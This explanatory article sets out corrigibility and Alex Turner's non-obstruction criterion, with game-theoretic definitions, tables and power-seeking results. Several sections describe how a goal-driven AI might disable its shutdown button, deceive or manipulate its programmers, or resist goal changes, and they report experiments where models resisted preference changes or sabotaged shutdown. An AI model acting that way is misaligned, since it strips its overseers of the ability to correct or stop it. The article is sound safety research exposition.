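# Non-obstruction: a weaker, formal alternative to corrigibility

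## What is corrigibility, and why look for something weaker?

Many AI safety researchers would like advanced AI systems to be corrigible. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down, and it does not manipulate them while they make up their minds. Non-obstruction is a looser property that does not strictly require an AI to accept correction. The alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed it in November 2020 as what people actually want when they ask for corrigibility. Roughly, an AI is non-obstructive if, for each of a wide range of goals people might have, switching it on leaves them at least as able to achieve that goal as leaving it off would.

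### The four criteria

The standard account of corrigibility comes from a short workshop paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). In it, an AI is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. Robert Miles suggested the name. Three of the four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of very capable AI. MIRI announced the paper in *New paper* (2014), some months before the workshop.

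The paper gives four conditions that a corrigible system must meet at the least:

1. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably assists them.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. If it creates other agents, those agents must be corrigible too.

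Without the fourth condition, an AI could comply with the letter of a shutdown request by switching itself off after handing its work to a copy with no off switch. The first condition is more debatable, because "tolerate" and "assist" are quite different demands. The wiki entry *Corrigibility* leaves active assistance out of its main definition because people might prefer an AI to stay passive about its own shutdown. This worry is understandable, since an AI eager to help its owners shut it down would have its own views about when they should do so.

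When programmers find a bug in ordinary software, they can easily stop the program and change it. Soares and colleagues say the difficulty arises with systems that are autonomous and generally intelligent enough to consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code or talking the programmers out of using it. They write that failure to produce corrigible agents would be sufficient reason to give up on a project.

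### Why an agent with a fixed goal may resist

The argument that such a system would resist relies on two ideas from decision theory. A payoff function (also called a utility function) is a rule that assigns each possible final outcome a number for how good it is. MIRI's researchers use the example of a function that scores the world by how many titanium cubes it contains. The expected value of a plan is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by probability. For example, a plan with a 70% chance of ten cubes and a 30% chance of none has an expected value of seven.

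Suppose an agent always picks the plan with the highest expected value. It will make ten cubes if it keeps running, but there is a 30% chance that its programmers will press a shutdown button before it has made any. It can disable the button, but doing so uses up one cube's worth of material. Leaving the button alone yields seven cubes on average, while disabling it yields nine for certain, so the agent disables it. It does this only because continuing to run leads to more cubes, not because it fears death or is hostile to the programmers.

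A change of goal is as bad as a shutdown by the agent's current goal, since an agent that stops caring about cubes will make fewer of them. Explaining the mistake does not help either. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that learns its programmers meant to give it another goal still judges the proposed change by its current one, so it still counts the change as a loss. It may even have a reason to hide the discrepancy. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give the more everyday example of a future, highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot might steer the conversation so that the person never asks to stop, or open a new chat window after the person has asked.

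Rewarding the agent for shutting down can fail in two ways. Suppose a shutdown on request is worth *c* cubes to it. Leaving the button alone then has an expected value of 7 + 0.3*c*, while disabling it is still worth 9, so the agent disables the button if *c* is below about 6.7. If *c* is above 10, the agent does better by behaving badly enough to guarantee that the programmers press the button, if it can. Soares and colleagues prove the general version for a simple three-step model. If the agent can give up some value to make a press less likely, a low enough reward gives it an incentive to do so. If it can give up some value to make a press more likely, a high enough reward gives it an incentive to do that, and the agent could end up deliberately doing harm to frighten people into pressing.

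In the cube example, a shutdown reward of exactly ten removes the incentive to tamper in either direction, but the agent's prospects change. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that collects MIRI's later explanations of the problem, describes how a setback lowers the expected reward from carrying on while the reward for shutdown stays the same, so the agent then prefers to have the button pressed.

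Two other patches considered in the 2015 paper also fail. Penalties for deception leave the agent with its original reason to mislead people, so it has a reason to look for ways of influencing their beliefs that the programmers' definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Making the agent uncertain about its goal helps only with the uncertainty that the programmers thought to include. The paper's example is an agent designed to maximise people's internal satisfaction while uncertain what that consists in. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. The paper concludes that none of the proposals it examines meets all its requirements.

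The argument concerns agents that rank outcomes by a fixed payoff function and choose accordingly. A trained language model may or may not be much like that, and experiments have left the question open. MIRI's researchers say they had long predicted the behaviour seen in a 2024 experiment, in which the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences changed. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objects that follow-up work found models of about equal capability that did not behave this way, which is hard to explain if intelligence itself produces the resistance. The same commenter cites a case in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and a later investigation attributed this to confusion about their instructions. A researcher at Palisade Research, the group that ran the shutdown tests, answers that confusion cannot fully explain the results, since some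 models subverted shutdown even after many explicit instructions about which order took priority. The incentive argument remains a common starting point. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026), for example, begins from the claim that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist changes, and then tries to construct goals that do not.

### Two meanings of the word

So far "corrigible" has meant that people can correct the machine and that it does not trick them out of doing so. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, uses the word much more broadly, for an AI that leaves its user in control. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI corrigible if it helps him find out whether he built the right AI and fix any mistakes; stay informed about its behaviour; make better decisions and clarify his preferences; acquire resources and keep effective control of them; and make sure that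 his AI systems go on doing all this.

The off switch plays a much smaller part in Christiano's account, where the agent acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. It turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers that at that moment, so its incentives don't need to be finely balanced. He thinks the usual argument about agents protecting their goals mostly fails to apply here, since the overseer also has preferences about whether the agent protects its goals. He also doubts that an AI needs a very accurate model of people to predict that they dislike being lied to. He expects a roughly corrigible system to tend to become more corrigible over time, because an agent that knows its overseer's preferences only approximately can still work out that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. He grants that an AI that learns such behaviour from training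 could still fail in unfamiliar conditions, and he calls the argument informal.

A system can be corrigible in one sense but not another. An AI might never touch its off switch or deceive anybody, yet volunteer nothing about what it is doing and give no help to a user who is trying to work out what to change. It would be corrigible in the literal sense, because people can correct it, but would fall well short of Christiano's list. Researchers who disagree about how hard corrigibility is to achieve may therefore be arguing about different properties. Turner complained in 2020 that the field was using the same word for several ideas, and he wanted each idea to have its own name. He kept "corrigibility" for the literal meaning, which requires both that people can actually modify the AI's behaviour and that the AI does not manipulate them. He included the second requirement because the power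 to correct an AI is of little use if the AI determines which corrections people will want. He would classify much of what Christiano describes as intent alignment, the property of an AI that tries to find out what people want and to bring it about.

Researchers still disagree about how much corrigibility should cover. Max Harms has argued that it should be the sole objective of a potentially superintelligent AI, and has listed the many properties it would include, without settling whether the list is complete or how to trade one property against another. *Simplifying Corrigibility* contrasts this approach with the one Hudson prefers, which is to cut the concept to a bare minimum and solve that. Nayebi (2026) restates the 2015 paper's requirements for a shutdown button as a formal definition.

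### Turner's question

Turner instead asked what people hope to gain from being able to correct an AI, and whether one could define that gain without first settling what counts as correction or manipulation.

Imagine an AI that hurts one randomly chosen person each day and otherwise does nothing. It doesn't resist being shut off or modified, and it manipulates no one. By the literal definition this AI is corrigible, but its actions and aims are plainly bad. Corrigibility gives its owners a way to stop the harm, which is very valuable, but the value comes from what they can do with that power. A shutdown button would be worthless if nobody ever had reason to press it and pressing it didn't lead to a better outcome.

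What people can do with that power depends on what they want, and Turner argues that people do not know exactly what their own goals are. So even if engineers could make an AI serve any goal they specified, they could not simply specify the right one. An AI built around a slightly wrong goal might then keep pushing the world towards a future that nobody wants. If people can correct the AI, they can survive the mistake, because they can notice that things are going badly by their own standards and change course. On this view, correction is valuable because it keeps people able to reach the outcomes they value, whatever those turn out to be, and Turner proposed making that the definition.

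He framed it as a game between two players, a human and an AI. A game tree is a diagram that shows which player chooses at each point and how each sequence of choices ends. For instance, a woman decides whether to switch on a gardening robot. If she does, the robot plants either roses or vegetables. If she does not, she either plants roses herself or leaves the bed bare. A policy specifies what a player does at every point where the choice is theirs. "Plant vegetables whenever switched on" is a policy for the robot. A payoff function assigns a number to each way the game can end, so someone who loves roses might give ten to roses, three to vegetables and zero to bare soil.

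Turner's game likewise begins with the human deciding whether to activate the AI. The AI passes his test if, for each of the many payoff functions the human might have, activating it leaves the human no worse off than keeping it off. Carey and Everitt, who later turned the idea into theorems about shutdown, introduce it more plainly by asking whether the agent would still obey if the human had a change of mind. They read Turner as offering an underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems.

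Non-obstruction is weaker than corrigibility because it doesn't prescribe any particular behavior, such as honesty, allowing repairs or responding to shutdown buttons. It counts manipulation against an AI only if it leaves people less able to get what they want. Turner still favored building AI that people can correct. It would be very hard to know in advance that an AI was harmless for a wide range of goals, so being able to modify it is a sensible precaution.

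Turner meant the test to describe what would happen if people deployed a given AI, not to serve as an instruction built into the AI. The test doesn't depend on how the AI works inside. The AI need not have a model of the human, an accurate picture of the world, or even a goal of its own, so the test also applies to a pocket calculator, and Turner thought it could be applied to a hiring decision. He acknowledged that nobody can write down how a real person would act under every goal that person might have. He also conceded that real people do not have exact payoff functions, but assumed they do in order to understand the simple case first.

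## When is an AI non-obstructive?

If people have exact payoff functions, Turner's test fits on one line. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals *S* if

for every goal *P* in *S*: V(*P*, pol(*P*), on, π) ≥ V(*P*, pol(*P*), off, π).

An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, whichever of those goals the human has, they do at least as well on average with the AI on as with it off.

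### The symbols

*P* is a payoff function, *S* is the set of payoff functions for which the AI must not get in the way, and π is the AI's policy. The same AI can be non-obstructive for one choice of *S* and obstructive for another. The human's first move leads to one of two positions, "on" or "off", although specifying what would happen if the AI stays off takes some care.

The human policy function, pol, takes in a goal and returns the human's best plan for achieving it. Turner wanted the function to reflect how capable people are, so "best" means the best that this person would manage. If someone who wants to paint walls blue would buy the wrong paint, pol returns a plan that includes buying the wrong paint.

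V is the expected payoff that results from all this, which Turner calls the human's attainable utility for the goal. The goal affects V in two ways, since it determines both how the person acts and how the result is scored. A woman who wants blue walls buys blue paint, and her score depends on how blue the walls turn out. If she had wanted green walls, she would have bought green paint and been scored on how green they were. So the test runs the game separately for each goal, rather than scoring a single future against all of them. The human's behavior changes between runs, while the AI's policy stays the same.

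The inequality allows a tie, so an AI that does nothing is non-obstructive. But the inequality must hold for each goal separately, so a gain on one goal cannot make up for a loss on another. Turner uses "power" to mean a person's average ability to achieve goals drawn from some distribution. An AI that is non-obstructive for *S* cannot reduce a person's power, however one weights the goals in *S*. An AI can still obstruct someone with a particular goal even if it leaves average power unchanged or raises it.

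### Pancakes, donuts and dogs

Turner illustrates the definition with a small game. The human first decides whether to switch on the AI. If it stays off, the human chooses between donuts and dogs. If the human switches it on, the AI chooses between donuts, dogs and a third option, pancakes, and the game ends.

The table shows the human's attainable utility for three goals, each of which assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other two. The last two rows extend Turner's game by letting the human make a choice after switching on the AI.

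| Situation | Wants dogs | Wants donuts | Wants pancakes | Goals obstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI off | 1 | 1 | 0 | (comparison) |
| AI forces pancakes | 0 | 0 | 1 | dogs, donuts |
| AI forces donuts | 0 | 1 | 0 | dogs |
| AI forces dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 | donuts |
| Added: AI hands the choice of donuts or dogs back | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Added: AI asks what the human wants and brings it | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

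An AI that forces donuts does not obstruct the goal of getting pancakes, because a person who wants pancakes would get nothing whether the AI is on or off. The test counts only losses relative to the situation without the AI, so it does not require the AI to provide pancakes just because it can.

Turner remarks that his game is not quite fair to the AI, because every choice obstructs some goal. Picking at random would not help. To match the first row, the AI would have to produce dogs with probability 1 for the person who wants dogs and donuts with probability 1 for the person who wants donuts. A random choice that ignores the person has the same odds in both cases, so the probabilities of dogs and donuts cannot both be 1.

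Real preferences come in degrees, and the test handles them the same way. Suppose someone gives 10 to dogs, 9 to pancakes and 0 to donuts. They would choose dogs if the AI stayed off, so an AI that forces pancakes on them lowers their score by 1. It strictly obstructs their goal, although they may not mind much. Suppose someone else gives 10 to pancakes, 6 to donuts and 2 to dogs. If the AI stayed off, they would take donuts and score 6. An AI that forces donuts on them leaves that score unchanged, while one that forces dogs on them lowers it by 4.

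The game also shows that an AI can fail the test without reducing the human's power, which is an average over goals. An AI that offered a choice between donuts and pancakes but withheld dogs would score 0 for dogs and 1 for each of the others. The total is the same as without the AI, so the human's power is unchanged if the three goals are equally likely. The AI still fails because a person who wanted dogs could have had them by leaving it off.

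### How one policy can serve goals it does not know

The AI in these examples has a single policy, which cannot depend directly on the human's goal because that goal is private. In the two successful rows of the table, the AI can still serve both someone who wants dogs and someone who wants donuts, because what the human does after the AI is on depends on what they want. Someone who wants dogs picks dogs or asks for them. The AI does not need to know the goal beforehand, because the human's actions reveal it.

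In the rows where the AI forces an outcome, the human's preferences have no further effect once the AI is on. Turner expresses this with mutual information, which measures how much one learns about one thing by observing another. Suppose the three goals are equally likely, and that a human who wants pancakes settles for donuts when pancakes are unavailable. With the AI off, the outcome gives about 0.92 bits of information about the goal, because dogs identify it for certain but donuts could mean the human wanted either donuts or pancakes. If the AI asks and brings what the human wants, the outcome always identifies the goal, which gives about 1.58 bits. If the AI forces pancakes, the outcome gives no information about what the human wanted.

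*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies this quantity in its own right, under the name goal revelation. It defines goal revelation as the mutual information between a human's hidden goal and the sequence of states that follows. This is zero whenever the human acts the same way for every goal, because a goal can affect the world only through the human's actions. The paper also distinguishes two reasons why a goal might stay hidden. People with different goals may behave identically, as the people who want donuts and pancakes do when the AI is off. Or they may behave differently with no visible effect, like a customer who keeps asking for dogs while the machine keeps serving pancakes.

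Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' main result is a lower bound on goal revelation that rises with the human's power, where power means a total built from the probabilities of reaching each candidate goal. Suppose a human would probably reach whichever of several mutually exclusive goals they had. An observer who guessed that the human wanted whatever came about would usually be right, so the outcome must reveal a good deal about the goal.

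The reverse does not hold. An AI could ask for an order and then bring donuts to anyone who asks for dogs, pancakes to anyone who asks for donuts, and dogs to anyone who asks for pancakes. The outcome still identifies the goal perfectly, but nobody gets what they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this in general: swapping the outcomes around leaves the mutual information unchanged while every chance of success falls to zero. This AI fails Turner's test, because it scores 0, 0 and 0, against 1, 1 and 0 with the AI off. This holds only if people go on ordering in the ordinary way. A customer who noticed the pattern could ask for pancakes to get dogs. If people would work this out, pol should include it, and the scores would recover.

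Influence over the world is also not enough if it doesn't help the human achieve their goals. Suppose a machine serves everybody pancakes but lets them choose among a thousand colours of napkin. The human's choices would greatly affect what happens, but not in ways that matter to any of the three goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant built to maximise the human's influence, known as empowerment, can choose an arrangement like this over one that lets the human attain every goal they might have.

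Still, Turner looked to empowerment for an existing method. He named *AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", as the only work he knew of that directly tried to build AI that makes people more able to pursue their goals. Its agent has no information about the human's goal, and it tries to remove obstacles while leaving the human to act. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the idea to more complicated settings and measures how much influence the human's actions have, given how the human actually behaves. This resembles Turner's use of pol, which also concerns what people would really do. The paper proves that raising this influence guarantees a minimum for the human's average reward under some strong assumptions. For example, the possible rewards must be spread evenly over the states of the world, and the human must be able to reach every state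 eventually. This guarantee is weaker than non-obstruction because the human could still do worse with the assistant than without it for some goals.

In principle, an AI could do much more than avoid obstructing the human. Turner describes a version of the game in which, on every turn, the human takes an ordinary action and also tells the AI which goal to pursue. The AI then makes the best move for that goal, taking into account how the human will act. Such an AI would do as well as possible for every goal that the human can communicate. Turner expects a trade-off in practice between how strongly an AI helps with each goal and how many goals it avoids obstructing.

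### Time limits, small losses and later moves

One of Turner's qualifications to the one-line definition is that attainable utility covers only a reasonable period, such as a year. Over a longer period, somebody might deploy another very powerful AI and change the world so much that the comparison would no longer reflect the first AI's effect. In a later exchange, he suggested imagining that people pursue their goals without the AI for about a month, so that a catastrophe that was coming anyway does not dominate the comparison.

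With a time limit of a year, an AI might be very useful throughout the year while making itself impossible to remove, and begin to get in people's way only afterward. A payoff function that rated only what people had enjoyed during the year would not reflect this. One remedy is to include goals that depend on people's position when the year ends, such as whether they can still run their own power stations. Such goals also help with slow projects. Nobody can harvest a new orchard within a year, but a payoff function can give credit for healthy young trees.

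Turner also allows a small loss, so attainable utility may be slightly lower with the AI on than with it off. He includes this margin to avoid trivial counterexamples. Running any machine uses some electricity, so a person whose only goal was the lowest possible electricity bill would be slightly worse off for switching it on. Without a margin, that goal alone would make almost any AI obstructive. A fixed margin makes sense only if the payoffs share a scale, say from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Otherwise, dividing all the payoffs by a thousand would make any loss a thousand times smaller without changing what anybody wanted. Turner's definition does not specify the size of the margin.

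Turner says that, strictly, the condition should hold throughout the part of the game after the AI is switched on, though he leaves this out of the formula for simplicity. This most naturally means that at each later point, and for each goal in *S*, the human should do at least as well with the AI running as they would if it stopped getting involved.

This can matter because V is an average over chance events. Suppose a woman can secure 5 points with the AI off. With it on, she is equally likely to get 12 or 0, and the AI prevents her from stopping it. Her expected score is 6, so the AI passes at the moment of activation. But half the time she will be stuck at 0 when she could have had 5 if the AI had let her take over.

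The stronger condition also protects people who change their minds. If the AI in the last row of the table took one order and then refused to take another, it would still score 1, 1 and 1 at activation, because the scores are for people who want the same thing throughout. But if someone orders pancakes and then decides they want dogs, the AI obstructs them from then on. To pass at later points, it has to keep taking instructions until the food arrives, or at least let the person cancel the order and get the dogs themselves.

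Carey and Everitt's formal version allows for a change of mind by pairing each alternative goal with a description of how the human's behaviour would change along with it. For example, a man who came to like a chatbot he had disliked might stop asking it to shut down. The AI is non-obstructive for a list of such pairs if, in every case, the human does at least as well as they would if the AI shut down. The paired behaviours play the same role as pol. However, Carey and Everitt compare the outcome with shutting down an AI that has already been acting, whereas Turner compares it with never switching the AI on.

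### Manipulation without a definition of manipulation

The formula has no term for manipulation. Turner saw this as an advantage because he found manipulation hard to define precisely and suspected that trying to define it directly was a mistake. He expected a good formal account to handle it indirectly, through its effect on what people can achieve.

His example is a person who asks an AI for help choosing shoes. If they would end up buying blue shoes whatever colour they had originally wanted, the AI is probably manipulating them. Suppose the shop sells five colours, and the person would find the right pair without help, whichever colour they wanted. If they would always buy blue with the AI's help, the AI obstructs their goal in the four cases where they wanted another colour.

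A single sale would not reveal this, because the buyer who wanted blue leaves happy, and an honest assistant might have said much the same things to them. One has to ask what would have happened if the buyer had wanted something else. Turner's definition therefore compares runs of the game with different goals. This makes it hard to apply to a real conversation, which happens only once.

It also matters that the buyers lose something by their own standards. If all the shoes except the blue ones fell apart within a week, and the buyers cared more about durability than colour, honest advice might lead them all to buy blue and leave them better off. Turner contrasts manipulation with persuasion that introduces true facts without selecting them to mislead. The effect of such facts depends on what the listener wants. A buyer who learns that the red pair leaks may choose another colour if they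 care about dry feet, while someone who loves red can still buy the red pair.

An AI might also try to change what people want. Suppose it talks a buyer out of their love of red shoes and they leave delighted with a blue pair. The test still scores the sale by the payoff function they had at the start, so their later satisfaction doesn't cancel the loss. But Turner assumes that people have a true payoff function they may not fully know, so an AI that helps a buyer realise they never much cared for red could raise their attainable utility, as measured by that function.

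Non-obstruction permits some manipulation. If an AI tricks each buyer into choosing the shoes that suit them best, nobody's attainable utility falls, as long as the payoff functions depend only on the shoes. To account for a buyer who minds being deceived, the outcomes would need to distinguish between getting the red pair honestly and getting it through a trick. This is possible in principle. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a goal about how events unfold, such as eating an apple after finishing a coffee, becomes a goal about a single state of the world if that state includes a record of earlier events.

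Benefits can also outweigh manipulation within the same goal. Carey and Everitt raise this problem for shutdown instructability, their own formal variant of corrigibility, with the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Turner's test has the same problem because V combines everything that happens into one number for each goal. A wide goal set reduces the problem. The AI might benefit a person who cared about the cure, but it would harm a person who cared only about keeping control of the computers, so it would fail the test if both goals were in *S*.

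An AI that tries to be non-obstructive may need more knowledge than the definition suggests. Turner credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with observing that the strongest forms of non-manipulation require an AI to know or learn human values. Turner argues that an AI trying to leave people no worse off for each of many goals has to distinguish persuasion that would help them from persuasion that would exploit their weaknesses. He thought it might still be possible to design AI that has no strong incentive to manipulate people, or whose manipulation does little damage, and he expected that AI built to empower people would often be like this.

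## Which goals count, and what does the attainable-utility landscape show?

People who use Turner's test have to decide which goals to put in *S*. It helps to see how an AI would affect the human under many different goals, which Turner shows with the attainable-utility landscape. This is a graph with the possible goals along the horizontal axis, where the height of the curve above each goal is how well the human would do if they had that goal.

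### Computing the landscape

Each point on the curve comes from a separate run of Turner's game, in which we suppose the human has a certain goal, let them act on it, and record their expected payoff. Running the game for every goal with the AI off gives one curve, and running it with the AI on gives a second. The AI obstructs any goal for which the second curve is below the first.

For each goal, the landscape shows how well people would do if they held that goal. This is easy to confuse with a calculation that predicts the one outcome people would bring about by default and scores it by many goals. Turner had to clear up this point when he discussed the idea with other researchers. The two calculations can disagree about whether an AI helps. Suppose a town can afford a library, a swimming pool or a park, and each is worth 50 points to a council that wants it and nothing to a council that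 doesn't. The present council wants a library, and scoring the library by all three goals gives 50, 0 and 0. The landscape is 50, 50 and 50, because a council that wanted a pool or a park would have built that instead.

Now suppose an AI takes over the budget and builds a pool regardless of what the council wants. The landscape becomes 0, 50 and 0. Compared with the original landscape, the AI has obstructed two goals and helped with none. It seems to have helped with the goal of getting a pool if we compare the new landscape with the scores for the default outcome instead.

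A flat landscape therefore means that people could achieve any of the goals about equally well if they tried, not that they end up with a bland compromise. Turner expects the landscape without the AI to be fairly flat, except for a few goals on which almost every outcome scores poorly, although people's own mistakes might produce spikes too. The single horizontal axis is a simplification, because goals differ in many ways and no line could place every goal next to all the goals it resembles. Turner doesn't think this matters much to the analysis.

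### Four goals and three AIs

The table below uses four goals from Turner's graphs, with invented scores out of 100. "Human values" stands for whatever people really want. The other three are to cover as much as possible in blue paint, to make as many paperclips as possible, and to cause as much torture as possible. The paperclip goal is that of the paperclip maximiser, a standard hypothetical AI.

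| Situation | Human values | Blue paint | Paperclips | Torture | Average | Goals obstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI off | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | (comparison) |
| Paperclip maximiser | 2 | 2 | 100 | 2 | 26.5 | human values, blue paint, torture |
| Empowering AI | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | none |
| Blue-paint helper that blocks torture | 55 | 95 | 55 | 5 | 52.5 | torture |

The paperclip maximiser creates a spike in the attainable-utility landscape. A human who wanted paperclips would do extremely well, but a human who wanted anything else would lose almost all control over what happens. Turner thinks that most policies that maximise a fixed reward would have this effect. Their designers would have to place the spike exactly on the human's goal, because a near miss could be almost as bad as a wide one. Turner borrows the example of a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks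 our dislike of boredom. It might replay one very good experience until the end of time, and people would do terribly by their own values.

The shape of the spike also depends on how capable people are. If they were much more capable than the paperclip maximiser, switching it on might hardly change their scores, because it couldn't stop them from getting what they wanted.

The empowering AI raises every score by 20. Turner's simplest example of such an AI gives people a lot of money and then shuts itself off. Money is useful for many goals, so the AI doesn't need to identify which one people have.

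The blue-paint helper raises the average score from 50 to 52.5 but cuts the score for torture from 50 to 5, so it is non-obstructive for the other three goals but not for all four. Most people would be glad that it blocks torture, but an AI with the scores for torture and human values swapped, 55 for torture and 5 for human values, would have the same average and be a disaster.

The landscape lets us rank some AIs without deciding which goals matter most. The empowering AI is better than no AI for every goal in the table. But the blue-paint helper is 25 points better than the empowering AI for someone who wants blue paint and worse for everyone else, so we can't rank those two without weighting the goals. Non-obstruction doesn't require a complete ranking, because it only compares each AI with what would happen without it.

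Turner also uses the landscape to measure impact. The impact on one goal is the difference between the two curves at that goal, and the total impact is the area between them. Adding up the absolute differences in the table gives 194 for the paperclip maximiser, 100 for the blue-paint helper and 80 for the empowering AI. These totals measure how much each AI changes people's prospects, but not whether the change is good. All of the empowering AI's 80 points are gains, while 144 of the paperclip maximiser's 194 are losses.

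### The effect of adding goals

Each goal added to *S* adds an inequality, so enlarging *S* can make the condition harder to meet but never easier. An AI that is non-obstructive for one set is therefore non-obstructive for every subset of it. In the table, all three AIs pass if *S* contains only paperclips. Adding human values makes the paperclip maximiser fail. Adding blue paint doesn't change which AIs pass, but adding torture makes the blue-paint helper fail as well.

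If *S* contains only the human's true goal, non-obstruction requires only that switching on the AI do no harm by that goal. People ultimately want at least this much, but they can't check for it directly if they don't know their true goal. This condition also allows the AI to take complete control if the result is good enough. Turner notes that an AI dictator built around people's initial values would obstruct most goals. Such an AI would pass if *S* contained only those values, but people couldn't change course if they had described their values wrongly.

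If *S* contains every possible payoff function, no AI can pass the test. One of these functions assigns 1 to every outcome in which the AI stays off and 0 to every outcome in which somebody switches it on. The human's attainable utility for this goal is therefore 1 with the AI off and 0 with it on, whatever the human or the AI does next. The AI fails because the test requires attainable utility to be at least as high with the AI on as with it off. Allowing a small margin doesn't help, because the loss is as large as the scale permits.

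Turner sets this goal aside as silly, but there are many others like it. For example, he imagines an agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe. Any irreversible action makes some goal impossible, but it needn't interfere with many goals that people might actually have. Turner argues that human values are harder to ruin because people mostly care about what the world is like, not about every detail of its history. If they still have energy, resources and time, they can usually build something good after a setback.

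This is convincing for shoelaces, but less so for AI. A woman might sincerely want to live in a town run by people, so she would be worse off if an AI ran it, however well. Her goal is reasonable, and if *S* includes it, the test correctly counts the AI as obstructing it. If she minds only slightly, the margin might cover her loss, or better services might make up for it. Whoever applies Turner's formula must therefore choose *S* by judging what people could reasonably want.

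Researchers can put formal conditions on the goal set, but these don't remove the need for judgement. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) treats a goal as a set of states of the world in which a person has got what they wanted. It requires every possible state to belong to at least one goal, so that the AI can't assume that nobody would want a particular state. A single goal that every state satisfies would meet this requirement, but no AI could obstruct it. At the other extreme, each final state could be a separate goal. If the description of a state includes whether anyone ever switched on the AI, some of these goals are achievable only if nobody does, and Turner's test is again impossible to pass.

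### Leaving out torture

If *S* includes torture, an AI fails the test when it makes its user any less able to torture people, so even an AI that called the police might fail. Turner suggested that leaving unambiguously catastrophic and immoral goals out of the set an AI supports would reduce the risk of misuse.

If *S* leaves out torture, an AI may obstruct that goal but doesn't have to. The empowering AI still passes, even though it raises the torturer's score from 50 to 70. Ensuring that an AI prevents torture would require a separate condition, such as a limit on how well the human can do at that goal.

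Turner expected this selective help to be difficult. He wanted to work out how to build AI that empowers people at all before trying to exclude the worst goals, partly because he was more worried about accidents than misuse. The AI can't observe a person's goal directly, so it might have to distinguish a torturer from a dentist by what they say and do, and the torturer has a reason to lie. A single person's goal set also doesn't address conflicts between different people's goals.

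### Why uncertainty favours a wide goal set

The risk of accidents is a reason to include more goals in *S*, because people who don't know exactly what they want might leave out the goal they actually have. If an AI is non-obstructive for *S*, and there is a 90% chance that *S* contains the human's true goal, then there is at least a 90% chance that switching on the AI won't lower the expected payoff for that goal. Adding other plausible goals to *S* raises this chance, but it also rules out more AIs.

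This protection isn't always worth having if people care only about the average result. Suppose engineers can build an AI that scores 100 for one goal of their choice and 2 for every other goal. They try to aim it at human values and succeed with probability *p*, so the expected score for human values is 100*p* + 2(1 − *p*). This is higher than the 50 points they would get with the AI off if *p* is above about 49%, and higher than the 70 points from the empowering AI if *p* is above about 69%. Engineers who were 80% confident would expect about 80 points and might take the risk.

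The argument for a wide *S* therefore depends partly on how likely people are to specify their values correctly and on whether they can recover from a mistake. If the engineers' AI has the wrong goal, people are stuck with a score of 2. An AI that is non-obstructive for a wide range of goals leaves them able to notice the mistake and build a better AI, as long as nobody else's AI prevents them. The calculation above doesn't include the value of this second attempt.

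### Non-obstruction and power

The averages in the table measure the human's power, in Turner's sense, with every goal weighted equally. Power has an exact connection with non-obstruction if we consider every possible weighting:

An AI is non-obstructive for *S* if and only if switching it on does not lower the human's power, no matter how the goals in *S* are weighted.

To prove this for a finite *S*, let *w*(*P*) be the weight on goal *P*. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Let *g*(*P*) be the human's attainable utility for *P* with the AI on, minus their attainable utility for *P* with it off. The change in the human's power is the sum of *w*(*P*) × *g*(*P*) over all goals in *S*.

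First, suppose the AI is non-obstructive for *S*. Then *g*(*P*) is at least zero for every goal. The weights are also at least zero, so no term in the sum is negative, and the human's power can't fall.

Suppose instead that the human's power doesn't fall under any weighting. For any goal *P* in *S*, one possible weighting gives *P* a weight of 1 and every other goal a weight of 0. The change in power is then *g*(*P*), so *g*(*P*) must be at least zero. Since *P* could be any goal in *S*, the AI is non-obstructive for all of them.

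For the blue-paint helper, equal weights give a gain of 2.5 points. If the other three goals share the remaining weight equally, the gain becomes a loss once torture has more than about 29% of the weight. With all the weight on torture, the loss is 45 points. To say that the helper increases human power, we have to choose a weighting. Non-obstruction avoids this choice by requiring that power doesn't fall under any weighting.

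The weighting also matters in Turner's mathematical work on power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. Future rewards count for less, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. They define the agent's power in a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over reward functions *R* of [V\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

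Here V\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward from the best possible policy for *R*, starting in *s*. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

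A different distribution of rewards can reverse this ranking. If the only reward comes from being in the dead end, the dead end has the most power. To account for this, Turner and colleagues consider every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. If one state offers copies of all the useful options available at another, the arrangements that give it more power are at least as numerous as those that give it less. This supports the intuition that more options mean more power, but it allows exceptions. Non-obstruction is stricter, because one exception among the goals in *S* makes an AI obstructive.

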